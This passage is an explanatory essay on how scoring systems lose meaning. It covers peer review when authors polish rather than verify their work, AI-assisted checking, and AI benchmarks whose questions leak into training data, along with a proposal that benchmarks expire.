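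In the model, authors also gain more from polishing their work, and less from making sure it is right, as checks become rarer and polishing becomes easier. Beyond a certain point, an author who cares only about the score does best to make no effort to be right. A journal can reach that point while its scores still look reliable, so its reputation is a poor guide to whether this has happened.

You et al. think that collapse is inevitable if submissions keep growing exponentially and the capacity to check them doesn't. That condition need not hold. They recommend using AI to run code and check evidence, not to imitate reviewers' opinions. The kernel of a proof assistant already checks formal mathematical proofs in a similar way. Where the checks are weaker, authors can game the machine too. You et al. cite an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which an automated assistant helped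 authors comply with a checklist, but authors could also satisfy it with made-up justifications.

### AI benchmarks

Developers measure what an AI model can do with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) note that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 report that material from several benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data. A model that has seen the questions may do well because it remembers them. This made higher scores harder to interpret, since some reflected only familiarity with the test rather than abilities that carried over to new problems.

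The usual response is to write new questions or keep them secret. Gasser and colleagues accept that this is necessary but expect every benchmark to decay eventually, so they want each one to expire unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. Their evidence supports using expiry dates better than it supports the claim that every benchmark will decay, because it mainly concerns fixed, public tests, and a model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended.
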